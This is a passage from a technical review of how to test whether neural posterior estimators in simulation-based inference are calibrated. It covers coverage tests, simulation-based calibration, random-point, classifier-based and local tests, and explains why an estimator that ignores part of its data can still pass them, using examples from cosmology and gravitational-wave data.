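Homer and colleagues simulated data sets of 450 numbers describing how the gravity of cosmic matter distorts the images of distant galaxies. The data depended linearly on three cosmological parameters and the noise was normally distributed, so the exact posterior was available for comparison. Before training an NPE or NLE network, they compressed the 450 numbers into a few summaries. The best compression requires the noise covariance matrix, which describes how errors in different measurements vary together. They tried the true matrix, a matrix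 estimated from simulations, a simplified estimate that ignored correlations, and a neural network that learned its own compression. They repeated each experiment 200 times, with new data and a newly trained estimator each time.

In every setting, the 68% and 95% regions contained the true parameters about as often as they should. With 200 repetitions, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points at the 68% level and 1.5 at the 95% level, so small errors in coverage could have gone unnoticed. The posteriors had the right width when the true covariance matrix was available and were too wide otherwise. With a neural compression and few simulations, the parameter errors were two to four times those of the exact posterior. The posteriors needed about 40,000 simulations to come close to the exact width.

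The conventional analysis that neural estimators replace does worse here unless it is corrected. It puts an estimated covariance matrix into a normal likelihood. Noise in the matrix adds scatter to the best-fitting parameters, and the reported width does not include it. Dodelson and Schneider calculated this effect in 2013. By their formula, estimating the matrix from 600 simulations makes the variance of the best fit four times as large in this problem. An uncorrected 95% interval for one parameter would then contain the truth only about 67% of the time.

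A poor compression throws information away, but the exact posterior given a poor summary is still calibrated, only wider. The least-squares estimator above became too narrow, but the neural posteriors widened to match because the neural estimator had little opportunity to learn noise, which narrows a posterior. Homer and colleagues used one set of simulations to build the compression and another to train the estimator, so the estimator's training data reflected how much the summaries really vary. The relation between the compressed data and the three parameters was also simple, which made it easy to learn.

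The conditions were also favourable. Homer and colleagues chose the network settings using 10,000 extra training simulations and another 10,000 for testing, far more than the smallest budgets they studied. They trained a new estimator for each repetition, so their coverage is an average over many training runs, and a single network could still give intervals that are too narrow.

### Diffusion, flow-matching and pretrained networks

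The networks in the 2022 benchmark were classifiers and normalizing flows. Many newer estimators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a posterior draw remains, or *flow-matching* models, which learn a velocity that carries noise to the posterior. *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software package for such models, reports that diffusion models can be slightly more accurate on problems with few parameters, particularly when simulations are limited, while flow matching tends to do better in high dimensions. It also states that a suitably weighted diffusion loss guarantees "mass coverage", which pushes the model to give some probability to every region where the true posterior has some. Mass coverage is weaker than correct expected coverage because a model can give a region some probability but far too little.

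Sampling can also introduce errors after these models are trained. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial review, explains that users can generate draws either by adding fresh randomness at each step or by following a deterministic path from the initial noise. Deterministic paths can collapse onto part of the posterior, which would make the estimated posterior too narrow. In the review's experiments, random steps were slightly more accurate on low-dimensional problems but not on high-dimensional ones. A calibration result applies to a network together with its sampler, so changing the sampler calls for a new test even if the network isn't retrained.

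Errors can also accumulate when a network trained on single observations has to combine many. The review warns of this for diffusion models, which add up the slopes of the log posteriors for the separate observations and correct for the prior. In the Gaussian example, suppose the network places the centre of every single-observation posterior 0.05 too high. That is 7% of a standard deviation, and coverage barely changes. After 100 observations, the combined centre is 0.099 too high, but the exact posterior standard deviation has fallen to 0.0995. The 95% region then contains the truth 83% of the time, and with 1,000 observations only about 12%. Errors accumulate in the same way when NLE multiplies likelihoods. A test on single observations is therefore weak evidence about the combined posterior, which needs its own test.

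Pretrained estimators change the overfitting problem more fundamentally. Vetter and colleagues used TabPFN, a network that its developers had already trained on a huge variety of synthetic tables. Given a table of simulations and an observation, it predicted the parameters one after another with no further training. Because its weights are not fitted to the simulations, it cannot memorize them in the usual way. Ideally, its predictions also include the uncertainty about the pattern in a small table, which was missing from the least-squares example.

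On most of the benchmark problems, its calibration was comparable to that of the five-network NPE ensemble. Vetter and colleagues also tested it on the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell, which has eight parameters. It was well calibrated with 1,000 and with 100,000 simulations but slightly overconfident with 10,000, so calibration did not steadily improve with more simulations. They point out that its posteriors were tight, which makes any small misplacement more visible.

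The drawback of this approach is that it depends on the synthetic training tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN learns to give the uncertainty that would be right if new data came from the same mixture of processes as those tables. A scientific simulator may not resemble that mixture. Good calibration on several benchmarks is encouraging, but each new simulator still needs its own calibration test.

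### Coverage in recent scientific applications

Some recent applications show clear overconfidence. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) estimates cosmological parameters from galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Its NRE model was overconfident, and a calibration step only partly corrected this.

*Simulation-based cosmological inference from optically-selected galaxy clusters with Capish* (2026) reports coverage over 60,000 simulations, with 5,000 posterior draws for each. The estimator tended to be overconfident because of parameter values near the edge of the prior, where the posterior has to stop abruptly. The problem disappeared away from the edge. The paper proposes training on a wide prior and testing within a narrower one. This is reasonable when the data are much more informative than the prior. Otherwise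 the test is no longer exact, because even a perfect posterior for the wide prior need not be calibrated on cases drawn from the narrow one.

In other applications, coverage depended on the number of training simulations. *Robust CMB B-mode analysis with Needlet-ILC and simulation-based inference* (2025) concerns a faint pattern in the polarization of the cosmic microwave background. Random-point tests showed substantial deviations with 5,000 or 10,000 training simulations and satisfactory coverage with 25,000. To be safe, the final analysis used 51,840.

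Some estimators also pass these checks. *Cosmology in the Einstein Telescope era* (2026) reports coverage close to the stated level for every parameter in 500 simulated catalogues from a planned gravitational-wave detector. *TILING I* (2026) reconstructs a three-dimensional map of the early universe, and the results of both its rank test and its random-point test stayed within two standard errors in 100 simulations. A pass is stronger evidence when the test uses more simulations. An estimator whose standard deviation is 10% too small has 46% coverage at the 50% level and 92% at the 95% level. With 100 cases, the standard error at the 50% level is 5 percentage points, so the test would usually miss this fault. A test with 500 cases would have a fair chance of detecting it at the 95% level.

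A neural estimator can also be better calibrated than a conventional analysis. *Reliable Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2025) compares the two on the same 500 simulated observations of the period when the first stars ionized the gas between galaxies. The conventional analysis, which assumed a normal likelihood, was clearly overconfident or biased, while a form of NRE trained to err towards caution was close to ideally calibrated.

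The degree of overconfidence may vary even within one application, so a single correction may not suit all the data. *Artifact-Conditioned Interval Diagnostics for Flow-Matching Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes tests of a flow-matching estimator on simulated gravitational-wave recordings, some clean and some with defects such as bursts of noise or missing frequencies. Rescaling the posteriors changed the coverage error by very different amounts depending on the defect. For a simpler estimator that returns a normal distribution, applying the same scale factor to a mixture of recordings increased the coverage error from 0.022 to 0.099.

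### How general is the finding?

It is well established that neural estimators can be overconfident. The problem affects several kinds of network, and researchers were still finding cases in 2026. The least-squares example shows that it can occur without a programming error or an unsuitable model. There is no comparable evidence that neural estimators usually are overconfident. Hermans and colleagues tested methods with largely fixed settings on a chosen set of problems. Applied researchers generally report the network they settled on after adjusting it, so the checks it passes show what careful work can achieve rather than how a first attempt would perform. Neither kind of evidence gives a failure rate for the field.

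The risk of overconfidence is greatest when the network must learn a lot from few simulations, when a sequential method relies on a poor first round, when the true parameters lie near the edge of the prior, or when a small error is repeated over many observations. It is lower when the network is trained on tens of thousands of simulations and takes only a few well-chosen summaries as input, though the strong-lensing and galaxy-cluster results suggest that no simulation budget should be assumed safe. It is still unclear whether the risk grows with the number of parameters. *TILING I* passes its rank test in a far larger parameter space than any in the 2022 benchmark, but the test examines one location in the map at a time, so it could miss most errors in the relations between locations.

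## Why can an estimator that ignores the data pass?

Most of the failures described so far were posteriors of the wrong width, which coverage tests detect best. An estimator can also fail by learning nothing. If a programming error shuffles the training set, so that each θ is paired with the x from another simulation, x carries no information about θ, and an NPE network minimizes its loss by returning the prior for every x. An NRE classifier that does no better than chance also leads to the prior, because d = 0.5 everywhere makes the ratio 1. Both estimators would pass an expected coverage test and a rank test on every parameter.

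### A proof in three lines

If an estimator always returns the prior, its credible region R is the same for every dataset. Therefore

coverage(1 − α) = E[ 1{θ\* ∈ R} ]

= ∫ over R of p(θ) dθ

= 1 − α

The second line holds because the test cases draw θ\* from the prior, and the third because R contains 1 − α of the prior probability. Deistler and colleagues warn users in their practical guide that an estimator that ignores the data can pass.

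The result extends to estimators that use only some of the data. Let t(x) be any part or summary of x, such as one measurement out of many or all the measurements rounded to whole numbers. Suppose the estimator returns the exact posterior given t(x). For any value of t, the true θ\* and the estimator's draws all come from p(θ | t). They are therefore exchangeable, and the ranks are uniform, just as they are for the full posterior. Modrák and colleagues prove this in general. Returning the prior is the extreme case in which t(x) is a constant.

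Two observations are enough to show what an estimator loses by ignoring data. Let θ follow N(0, 1) as before, and let x₁ and x₂ be independent draws from N(θ, 1). The table gives intervals for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

| Data used | Posterior | 95% region | Expected coverage | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both observations | N((x₁ + x₂)/3, 1/3) | −0.13 to 2.13 | 95% | 0.549 |
| Only x₁ | N(x₁/2, 1/2) | −0.39 to 2.39 | 95% | 0.347 |
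| None | N(0, 1) | −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% | 0 |

All three estimators pass any test that uses only the parameters, no matter how many test cases there are. An example is the cosmological posteriors in the previous section that were too wide but had good coverage.

The loss of information can be large in practice. Cuceu, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing the assumptions*, trained networks on simulated 11.6-day recordings from LISA, a planned gravitational-wave detector in space. Some networks received the detector's three data channels and the correlations between them. Others received one channel, or three channels without the correlations. For six parameters that describe noise in the optical measurements, the network with all the data gave a posterior that matched a reference computed from the exact likelihood. Its posterior had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 3.0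 for the prior. The networks with less data gave posteriors about twenty times wider, almost as wide as the prior. Cuceu and colleagues therefore say that rank tests on parameters certify calibration but not full use of the data.

### Test quantities that include the data

SBC cannot detect an estimator that returns the prior if the test quantity depends on the parameters alone. Modrák and colleagues showed that it can if the test quantity also depends on the data, although many researchers had believed that it never could.

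The errors of such an estimator cancel across datasets. In the example with two observations, the true θ lies in the upper half of the prior 80% of the time when their mean is positive and 20% of the time when it is negative. The average is 50%, as it would be for a correct posterior. A tester could examine the two groups separately, but finer groups leave fewer test cases in each. It is more efficient to rank a test quantity that makes the errors add up, such as θ when the mean is positive and −θ when it is negative. The true value of this quantity falls in the upper half in 80% of all cases. The test is still valid, for the same reason that ranking by log q(θ | x) is.

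Modrák and colleagues prove that for any difference between the estimated and exact posteriors, some data-dependent test quantity will expose it. The ratio of the two posterior densities, p(θ | x)/q(θ | x), always works, because its ranks are uniform only if the posteriors agree, apart from differences that have probability zero. The ratio can't be used directly, since it requires the exact posterior, but it can guide the choice of test quantity. If q is the prior, the ratio equals p(x | θ)/p(x), which for a fixed x orders parameter values the same way as the likelihood. If q is the exact posterior given t(x), the ratio orders them by p(x | t, θ), the likelihood of whatever the estimator left out.

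This supports the paper's advice to rank the *joint likelihood*, p(x | θ) for the whole dataset, as well as the individual parameters. In the example, the true θ should have a higher joint likelihood than a random posterior draw half the time. This happens 62% of the time with the estimator that uses only x₁ and 75% of the time with the one that returns the prior.

The paper's simulated case studies show how many test cases this takes. The model has two unknown means, and each observation is a pair of numbers with a correlation of 0.8.

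- With three observations and a posterior equal to the prior, every likelihood-based quantity showed large discrepancies after a handful of simulations. The two means, their sum, their difference and their product all passed.
- With three observations and a posterior that ignored one of them, the joint likelihood needed about 20 simulations to reveal the problem reliably. The likelihood of the ignored observation alone showed a larger discrepancy, while that of an observation the posterior had used passed.
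- With twenty observations and one ignored, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored observation still revealed the fault fairly quickly.

In the last case, there was only a small error to detect. In the one-parameter Gaussian example, ignoring one of the twenty observations loses 0.024 of the 1.52 nats of information about the parameter. Ignoring an observation matters more if it is the only one that informs some parameter, and then a test quantity that depends on that observation would be worth adding.

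The joint likelihood is not the most sensitive quantity for every fault. When Modrák and colleagues tested code for a set of ordered proportions, the error was in the formula for the prior. One of the parameters and the log prior density revealed this error much sooner than the likelihood did. A tester can check more quantities, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What can replace the likelihood?

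In simulation-based inference, the joint likelihood is usually unavailable, but the tester can use an approximation instead. A correct posterior passes with any function of θ and x that they fix in advance, so a poor approximation makes the test less sensitive but can't cause a false alarm.

One substitute is a learned likelihood. *JANA* (2023) trains a likelihood network alongside the posterior network and includes a test of their joint calibration. Another is a learned ratio of likelihood to evidence. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) learns this ratio with a logistic regression that separates matched pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones. The paper explains that the regression needs features that combine parameters and data, such as products, because the parameters alone have the same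 distribution in both kinds of pair, and so do the data. In the Gaussian example with two observations and mean x̄, the log ratio is 2x̄θ − θ² plus terms that do not involve θ, and only the product x̄θ connects the parameter to the data.

However, a learned substitute can easily have the same fault as the estimator. The ratio in that paper uses a summary taken from the posterior network instead of the raw data, and the paper notes that even a perfect ratio would then lead only to the posterior given that summary. As a test quantity, this ratio could not reveal anything the summary had lost, because an exact posterior given t(x) passes with every test quantity that depends on the data only through t(x). The same is true of a likelihood or ratio network that shares its data-compressing layers with the estimator under test. A crude quantity computed from the raw data, such as a parameter multiplied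 by one measurement, may then be more useful than a sophisticated one.

### Distances from random points

Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, introduced the random-point tests mentioned earlier, which need no likelihood. They call the method TARP, for "Tests of Accuracy with Random Points". For each test pair (θ\*, x), the tester does the following:

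1. Choose a reference point θᵣ in the parameter space.
2. Draw M values from the estimated posterior.
3. Record f, the share of draws that are closer to θᵣ than θ\* is.

The estimated coverage at any level is the share of test pairs with f below that level. The credible regions here are balls around θᵣ instead of highest-density regions.

The accompanying theorem is strong. If expected coverage is right at every level, for every rule θᵣ(x) that assigns a reference point to each dataset, then the estimator equals the exact posterior. (Both densities must be continuous, and the estimator must give some probability to every place where the exact posterior does.) To see why, consider very small balls. Correct coverage then requires

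∫ p(x) · p(θᵣ(x) | x) / q(θᵣ(x) | x) dx = 1

If this holds for every rule, the tester can move the reference points for a few datasets, keep the rest fixed, and still get 1. For any given x, the ratio p/q must therefore be the same at every θ. Since both densities integrate to 1, the ratio is 1.

The argument requires being able to move the reference point for some datasets and not others. If θᵣ is instead the same for every dataset and q is the prior, the integral is the exact posterior density at θᵣ, averaged over datasets and divided by the prior density there. Exact posteriors average to the prior, so the result is 1 and the estimator passes. The same happens at every other level, because distance from a fixed point depends only on θ. The estimator also passes if the reference points are drawn at random, independently of x.

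Lemos and colleagues confirmed this with a standard normal prior and 50 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. An estimator that returned the prior missed all the information in the data, which is about 4.3 nats by the formula for Gaussian models. Over 500 simulations, it still had the right coverage, both for highest-density regions and with random reference points chosen independently of the data. The coverage curve moved off the diagonal when they set each reference point to the first measurement plus a random number between 0 and 1. It stayed much closer to the diagonal when the reference points depended only weakly on the data.

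The reference points must also depend on the right part of the data. In the example with two observations, the estimator that uses only x₁ passes if θᵣ = x₁. If θᵣ = x₂, then 65% of the time, instead of 50%, the true value is closer to the reference point than a posterior draw is, so the test can detect that the estimator ignores x₂. A real dataset is seldom a point in the parameter space, so a tester would need a separate rule to turn raw data into a rough parameter estimate. Some of the cosmological estimators in the previous section passed random-point tests, but this isn't evidence that they had learned from the data unless the reference points varied with the data.

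Reference points that don't depend on the data still catch other faults. Lemos and colleagues constructed a biased estimator with perfect coverage for highest-density regions, and TARP detected the bias using reference points drawn from the prior. It also distinguished an exact method for reconstructing galaxy images with 256 parameters from a slightly biased one.

### Letting a classifier choose the test quantity

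Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative calibration*, object that the choice of test quantity in SBC is somewhat arbitrary, that testing many quantities creates a multiple-testing problem, and that a p-value does not measure how wrong a posterior is. They replace the rank test with a classifier that learns the test quantity from simulations. For each simulated dataset, the tester keeps the pair (θ\*, x) and makes another by replacing θ\* with a draw from the estimated posterior, then trains the classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart. If the estimated posterior is exact, both kinds have the same distribution, and accuracy on new pairs should be 50%.

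The classifier must take x as input as well as θ. Without x, it would compare prior draws with posterior draws pooled over all datasets. If the estimator returns the prior, both sets come from the prior and the classifier can't tell them apart. With x, classifying this estimator's draws is the same task used to train NRE, so the true ratio of likelihood to evidence determines the best classifier. In the example with two observations, the best possible accuracy is about 70% against the prior and 61% against the estimator that uses only x₁. If the classifier is given x₁ but not x₂, its accuracy against the estimator that uses only x₁ falls to 50%.

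The classifier's loss also indicates how large the error is. With equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, log 2 minus the cross-entropy on new pairs is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions. This divergence measures the mismatch between the distributions and is zero only when they are identical. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the labels many times and checks how often a result at least as good occurs by chance. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses this kind of classifier together with SBC and treats accuracy well above chance as a sign of insufficient training or remaining bias. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, as with the classifier tests for learned ratios.

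### Does the output respond to the input?

A check that takes less computation is to replace the network's input with random noise or zeros and see whether its predictions change. It came out of a failed experiment in *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (Deep, 2026), which trains networks to predict how far an estimate computed from a sample is likely to be from the truth. An early version seemed to work extremely well, but all the training examples from one data-generating process had the same target, so the network could reach the lowest loss by memorizing the target and ignoring the sample. Its predictions stayed the same when the input was replaced with noise or zeros.

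Deep now runs a *width-tracking diagnostic* in every experiment. It computes the correlation, across test datasets, between the logarithms of the predicted and true widths of 95% intervals. It also feeds the network pure noise and measures how much its predictions change. A network that ignores its input scores zero on both measures. The final networks had correlations between 0.95 and 1.00.

The noise check takes seconds and doesn't require knowing the right answer, so there is little reason to skip it. The correlation is harder to obtain because it requires the true widths, which are usually unavailable in simulation-based inference. It also doesn't suit problems like the Gaussian example, where the exact posterior has the same width for every dataset, so a tester would have to track the posterior's centre instead. Neither check would flag the estimator that uses only x₁, because it responds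 strongly to its input.

### Measuring information beside calibration

Calibration therefore needs a companion measure. Delaunoy uses information gain, which in symbols is

gain = E[ log q(θ\* | x) − log p(θ\*) ]

The exact posterior achieves the highest possible value, which is the *mutual information* between parameters and data. Any other estimator falls short by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and its own. The first term alone, the *log score*, ranks estimators in the same order, but its value changes with the units of θ and has no natural zero.

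Contraction is easier to compute when only posterior draws are available. In the two-observation example it is 2/3, 1/2 and 0. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) reports contraction beside coverage. However, contraction uses only the reported widths and never the true parameters. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) adds a measure of how closely the posterior mean follows the true value across test cases, which also needs only draws from the estimator.

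Information gain can't replace a calibration test, even though it compares the posterior with the truth. Suppose an estimator uses both observations and centres its posterior correctly, but reports a standard deviation 32% too small. Its gain is 0.347 nats, the same as that of the calibrated estimator that uses only x₁. A coverage test distinguishes them, because the first estimator's 95% intervals contain the truth 81% of the time and the second's contain it 95% of the time.

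It is harder to know how much information gain to expect. The maximum depends on the likelihood, so it is unknown for most simulators. A gain of 0.347 nats is the maximum from one observation, but only 63% of the maximum from two. In the LISA study, a posterior close to the prior for the optical noise parameters meant that a network lacked data it needed. For six other parameters, which describe noise in the detector's free-floating test masses, the reference posterior from the exact likelihood was also mostly close to the prior, so a wide posterior was correct. Calibration tests and information gain could give the same results in both cases, and the reference was needed to distinguish them. Cuceu and colleagues have no such reference for their most realistic simulations, which include gaps in the data and repeated instrument glitches.

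No estimator can exceed the maximum gain on average, so if a new network achieves a higher gain than an old one, the old one was missing something. But if several networks achieve the same gain, they may have reached the maximum, or they may all use the same inadequate summary. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) addresses the cause by training the summary to bring the posterior given the summary closer to the posterior given all the data. Better summaries lose less information, but a higher gain does not show how much is still missing. A rank test with a quantity computed from the raw data does not require knowing the maximum, so it can reveal a loss that every available network shares, provided that the quantity responds to the part of the data they all discard.

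## Do average results hold for the dataset in hand?

SBC and expected coverage average over thousands of simulated datasets, but a scientist usually has one real dataset to interpret. An estimator can be right on average and wrong for that dataset, because errors for different datasets can cancel. *Local calibration* means the estimator's probabilities are right for one dataset x. It is hard to test because a simulator almost never produces the same dataset twice, so a tester has at most one true parameter value for each x.

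### An estimator that cannot see the sign

In the Gaussian example, suppose a preprocessing error removes minus signs, so the network receives |x| instead of x. The ideal network then returns the exact posterior given |x|, an equal mixture of N(|x|/2, 1/2) and N(−|x|/2, 1/2). For both x = 2 and x = −2, this estimator gives a 50% probability that θ is positive. The exact posterior given x, N(x/2, 1/2), gives 92% for x = 2 and 8% for x = −2.

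Because it returns an exact posterior given a summary of the data, the estimator still passes every rank test on θ.

Its credible regions even have the correct coverage for each dataset separately. The 95% region for x = 2 runs from −2.16 to 2.16. Because this region is symmetric around zero, it contains θ 95% of the time for both x = 2 and x = −2. The interval is therefore valid, though wider than the exact interval of −0.39 to 2.39, but a scientist who asks whether the effect is positive gets a badly wrong probability. Correct coverage at a given x is thus a weaker property than local calibration.

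### Fixing the true value instead of the dataset

A tester can also easily fix the true parameter value and simulate many datasets from it. This measures coverage at that parameter value, not for the dataset in hand, and even an exact posterior can miss the stated level. In the Gaussian example, the exact 95% region contains the truth 99.4% of the time when θ = 0 and 78% of the time when θ = 2. The exact posterior comes close to the stated level if the prior is flat and the posterior is roughly normal and much narrower than the prior. Confidence sets that are valid at every parameter value need a different construction.

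Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, ran such a test on a problem from cosmology. Its single parameter, f_NL, measures how far the initial ripples in the universe departed from a normal distribution. They trained a form of NRE on 800 simulations with f_NL between −300 and 300, and used another 200 for validation. The trained networks passed SBC and random-point tests on 200 cases. They then applied the networks to another 1,000 simulations, all with f_NL = 0, and compared the results with posteriors from a conventional normal likelihood.

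The networks received three summaries of how matter clusters, separately and together. The power spectrum measures how strongly matter clusters at each scale, the bispectrum measures correlations among three waves at a time, and the wavelet coefficients come from repeatedly filtering the density map. The table shows how often the credible regions contained the true value of zero.

| Data | Likelihood, 68% region | Likelihood, 95% region | NRE, 68% region | NRE, 95% region |
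|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 71% | 97% | 58% | 93% |
| Bispectrum | 72% | 99% | 60% | 95% |
| Power spectrum and bispectrum | 71% | 97% | 62% | 96% |
| Wavelet coefficients | 70% | 97% | 59% | 91% |
| All three | 73% | 98% | 60% | 91% |

The two methods agreed well on where the posterior was centred. For the power spectrum, the rank correlation was 0.97 between their posterior means, but only 0.48 between their posterior standard deviations and −0.18 between their values of kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. The NRE posteriors tended to have sharper peaks and heavier tails, which fits their low coverage at the 68% level and nearly correct coverage at the 95% level.

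The earlier tests may have missed this because they averaged over f_NL, or because they used too few test cases. If a normal posterior were narrow enough to give 58% coverage at the 68% level for every true value, its cumulative rank curve would depart from the diagonal by about 0.05. With 200 cases, a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects uniformity only when the departure exceeds about 0.096, so it would usually miss the fault. Alokda (2026), in a talk also titled *Coverage is not enough*, accepts that coverage is enough in theory. In practice, testers would have to sample each part of the prior many times, which might take more simulations than the training did.

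### The combined posterior, and whether the comparison is fair

The clearest failure came when Alokda and colleagues combined the power spectrum with the bispectrum. More data should usually narrow a posterior. With the likelihood-based method, the combined posterior was no wider than either separate posterior in 84.3% of the simulations. With NRE, this happened in only 6.7% when they chose the training settings by SBC and 19.8% when they chose them by loss.

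They call these posteriors underconfident. But posteriors that were too wide around an accurate centre would contain the truth too often, and these contained it 62% and 96% of the time. Their centres must therefore also have been less accurate, so the network seems to have lost information. Coverage tests are poor at detecting such a loss, and the random-point test could not make up for this because it drew its reference points from the prior, independently of the data. Comparing the average information gain of the combined network with that of each separate network would be a more direct check and needs no likelihood.

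The likelihood-based posterior assumes that the summaries vary normally around their mean, so whether it is a fair standard depends on the data. Alokda and colleagues applied six tests of normality. The power spectrum passed all of them, but the bispectrum, alone or combined with the power spectrum, passed only one. The standard also had an advantage because its covariance matrix came from 800 additional simulations at f_NL = 0, the value under test. Differences in the tails are therefore credible evidence against NRE when the power spectrum is used alone, but weaker evidence when the bispectrum is used.

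Two results do not depend on the standard. First, NRE's combined posteriors were usually wider than its separate ones. Second, the study compared its main form of NRE, a more cautious form of NRE, and NPE on the power spectrum. All three passed the calibration tests, but the widths they gave for the same dataset often differed noticeably, typically by up to 10–25%, so at most one of them can be right.

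### Estimating coverage as a function of the data

The *local coverage test* uses similar datasets in place of repeated ones. Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, start from u, the probability that the estimated posterior places below the true value. This is the continuous version of the rank. If the posterior is correct at x, u falls below any level α with probability α.

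For each α on a grid, the tester labels each simulated test pair 1 if u is below α and 0 otherwise, then fits a regression that predicts the label from x. The fitted value r(x, α) estimates how often u falls below α for datasets like x. The test statistic is the average of (r(x, α) − α)² over the grid. To get a p-value, the tester repeatedly replaces the values of u with uniform random numbers and refits the regressions.

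For the estimator whose preprocessing discards the sign of x, u is below 0.5 in 8% of cases at x = 2 and in 92% at x = −2. A regression on x would quickly detect this difference, but one that used the same faulty preprocessing would estimate 50% everywhere.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a neural network estimated the rotation angle of simulated galaxies from 20-by-20-pixel images. Nine tenths of the galaxies were nearly round and the rest were elongated. They picked the network with the lowest loss among those they tried. The local test showed that this network generally fitted the round galaxies well but was severely biased for the elongated ones. An average over all galaxies gives the elongated ones little weight, so it is a poor guide to how well the network works for an elongated galaxy.

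The test can use the same simulations as an ordinary rank test, but it needs many regressions, about 4,000 for 20 levels and 200 random repetitions. It also assumes that coverage changes smoothly with x and that enough test cases lie near the dataset of interest. It examines one parameter, or one function of the parameters, at a time. Zhao and colleagues offer a version for several parameters that ranks by posterior density, but they point out that a wrong posterior can pass it. The estimator that has no access to the sign is an example, because its highest-density regions have the right coverage at every x.

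Statisticians have developed similar tools for *conformal prediction*, a method that adjusts prediction sets until their average coverage is right. No method can guarantee the right coverage for every x without further assumptions, so users need to measure how far coverage is from the target. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to predict from x the probability that the set contains the truth. If coverage is 95% everywhere, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting 95%. Any improvement on new cases gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error, on how far local coverage is from 95%. If coverage were 99% for half the datasets and 91% for the rest, the average would still be 95%, but an ideal classifier would reveal an average deviation of 4 percentage points.

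In one demonstration by Braun and colleagues, a standard conformal method had an estimated average deviation of about 7.6 points. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes a related tool that reports shortfalls and excesses separately, which is useful because a shortfall is usually more harmful than an excess. Both tools can be applied to credible regions from a neural posterior. Since they check only whether a region contains the true value, they too would pass the symmetric regions of the estimator that cannot detect the sign.

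### A classifier evaluated at one dataset

The classifier test in the previous section learns to distinguish true parameter values from posterior draws, each paired with its dataset. Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, turn it into a local test. They train the classifier on pairs from many simulated datasets, then evaluate it only at the observed dataset x₀, using draws from the estimated posterior q(θ | x₀). An ideal classifier would give each draw the probability

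d(θ, x₀) = p(θ | x₀) / [p(θ | x₀) + q(θ | x₀)]

where p is the exact posterior. This is 1/2 for every θ if the estimate is right at x₀. The test statistic is the average squared distance of d from 1/2, and retraining the classifier with shuffled labels shows how large it can be by chance.

For the estimator that is insensitive to the sign, with x₀ = 2, the ideal classifier gives 0.66 at θ = 1 and 0.03 at θ = −1. The test therefore detects the error and shows where it is, since a value below 1/2 means the estimate places too much probability at that θ.

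Linhart and colleagues tried L-C2ST on a model of brain signals with four parameters and time series of 1,024 points. They trained an NPE network on 50,000 simulations and used another 10,000 for the checks. Rank tests on the separate parameters detected no error. Expected coverage revealed an error but could not show which datasets it affected. L-C2ST showed that the error grew as one parameter, the gain, moved from the middle of its prior range towards either edge.

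The test needs extra simulations and at least one trained classifier. On a five-parameter version of the SLCP problem with 10,000 calibration simulations, computing the statistic took 4 to 34 seconds, compared with 530 to 957 seconds for a local version of the density-based coverage test. Getting a p-value takes many times longer with either test, because the tester has to retrain for every shuffle. For normalizing flows, Linhart and colleagues reduce this work by running the true parameters backwards through the flow. The results should follow a standard normal distribution, so testers can train the classifiers for the chance comparisons once and reuse them for other estimators.

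L-C2ST mainly assumes that its classifier is close to ideal near x₀. This assumption failed on the SLCP problem, and the test made the posterior estimates look better than they were. As the posterior network received more training simulations, the L-C2ST statistic fell much faster than the same statistic computed with draws from the exact posterior. Deistler and colleagues warn that, in general, local checks which train their own networks can introduce their own errors. A pass is therefore weak evidence unless tests show that the classifier can detect errors of the relevant size.

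### SBC around the observed data

*Posterior SBC* trains no additional network. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, use the fact that today's posterior is the prior for tomorrow's data. The steps are the same as in ordinary SBC, but they start from the observation:

1. Draw θ\* from the estimated posterior given the observed data.
2. Simulate a new dataset from θ\*.
3. Estimate the posterior given the observed and new data together.
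4. Rank θ\* among draws from that posterior, and repeat.

In the Gaussian example with observation x = 2, θ\* comes from N(1, 1/2). A new value x′ comes from N(θ\*, 1), and the exact posterior given both x and x′ is N((2 + x′)/3, 1/3). The ranks are uniform if both posteriors are exact.

Posterior SBC concentrates the test on parameter values that matter for the data in hand. Säilynoja and colleagues tested Markov chain Monte Carlo on two mathematically equivalent ways of coding a model with 50 groups of five measurements. Ordinary SBC detected no problem with either in 500 repetitions. Posterior SBC showed that one sampled badly when the groups differed a lot and the other when they differed little. In a predator–prey model, ordinary SBC suggested a problem, but posterior SBC found none for the historical record of lynx and hare pelts. The problem seems to have come from parameter combinations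 that the real data ruled out.

They also tested two amortized networks for models of human decision-making on two real datasets. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. With posterior SBC, one network showed a minor problem on one dataset, and the other was severely miscalibrated for one parameter on both datasets.

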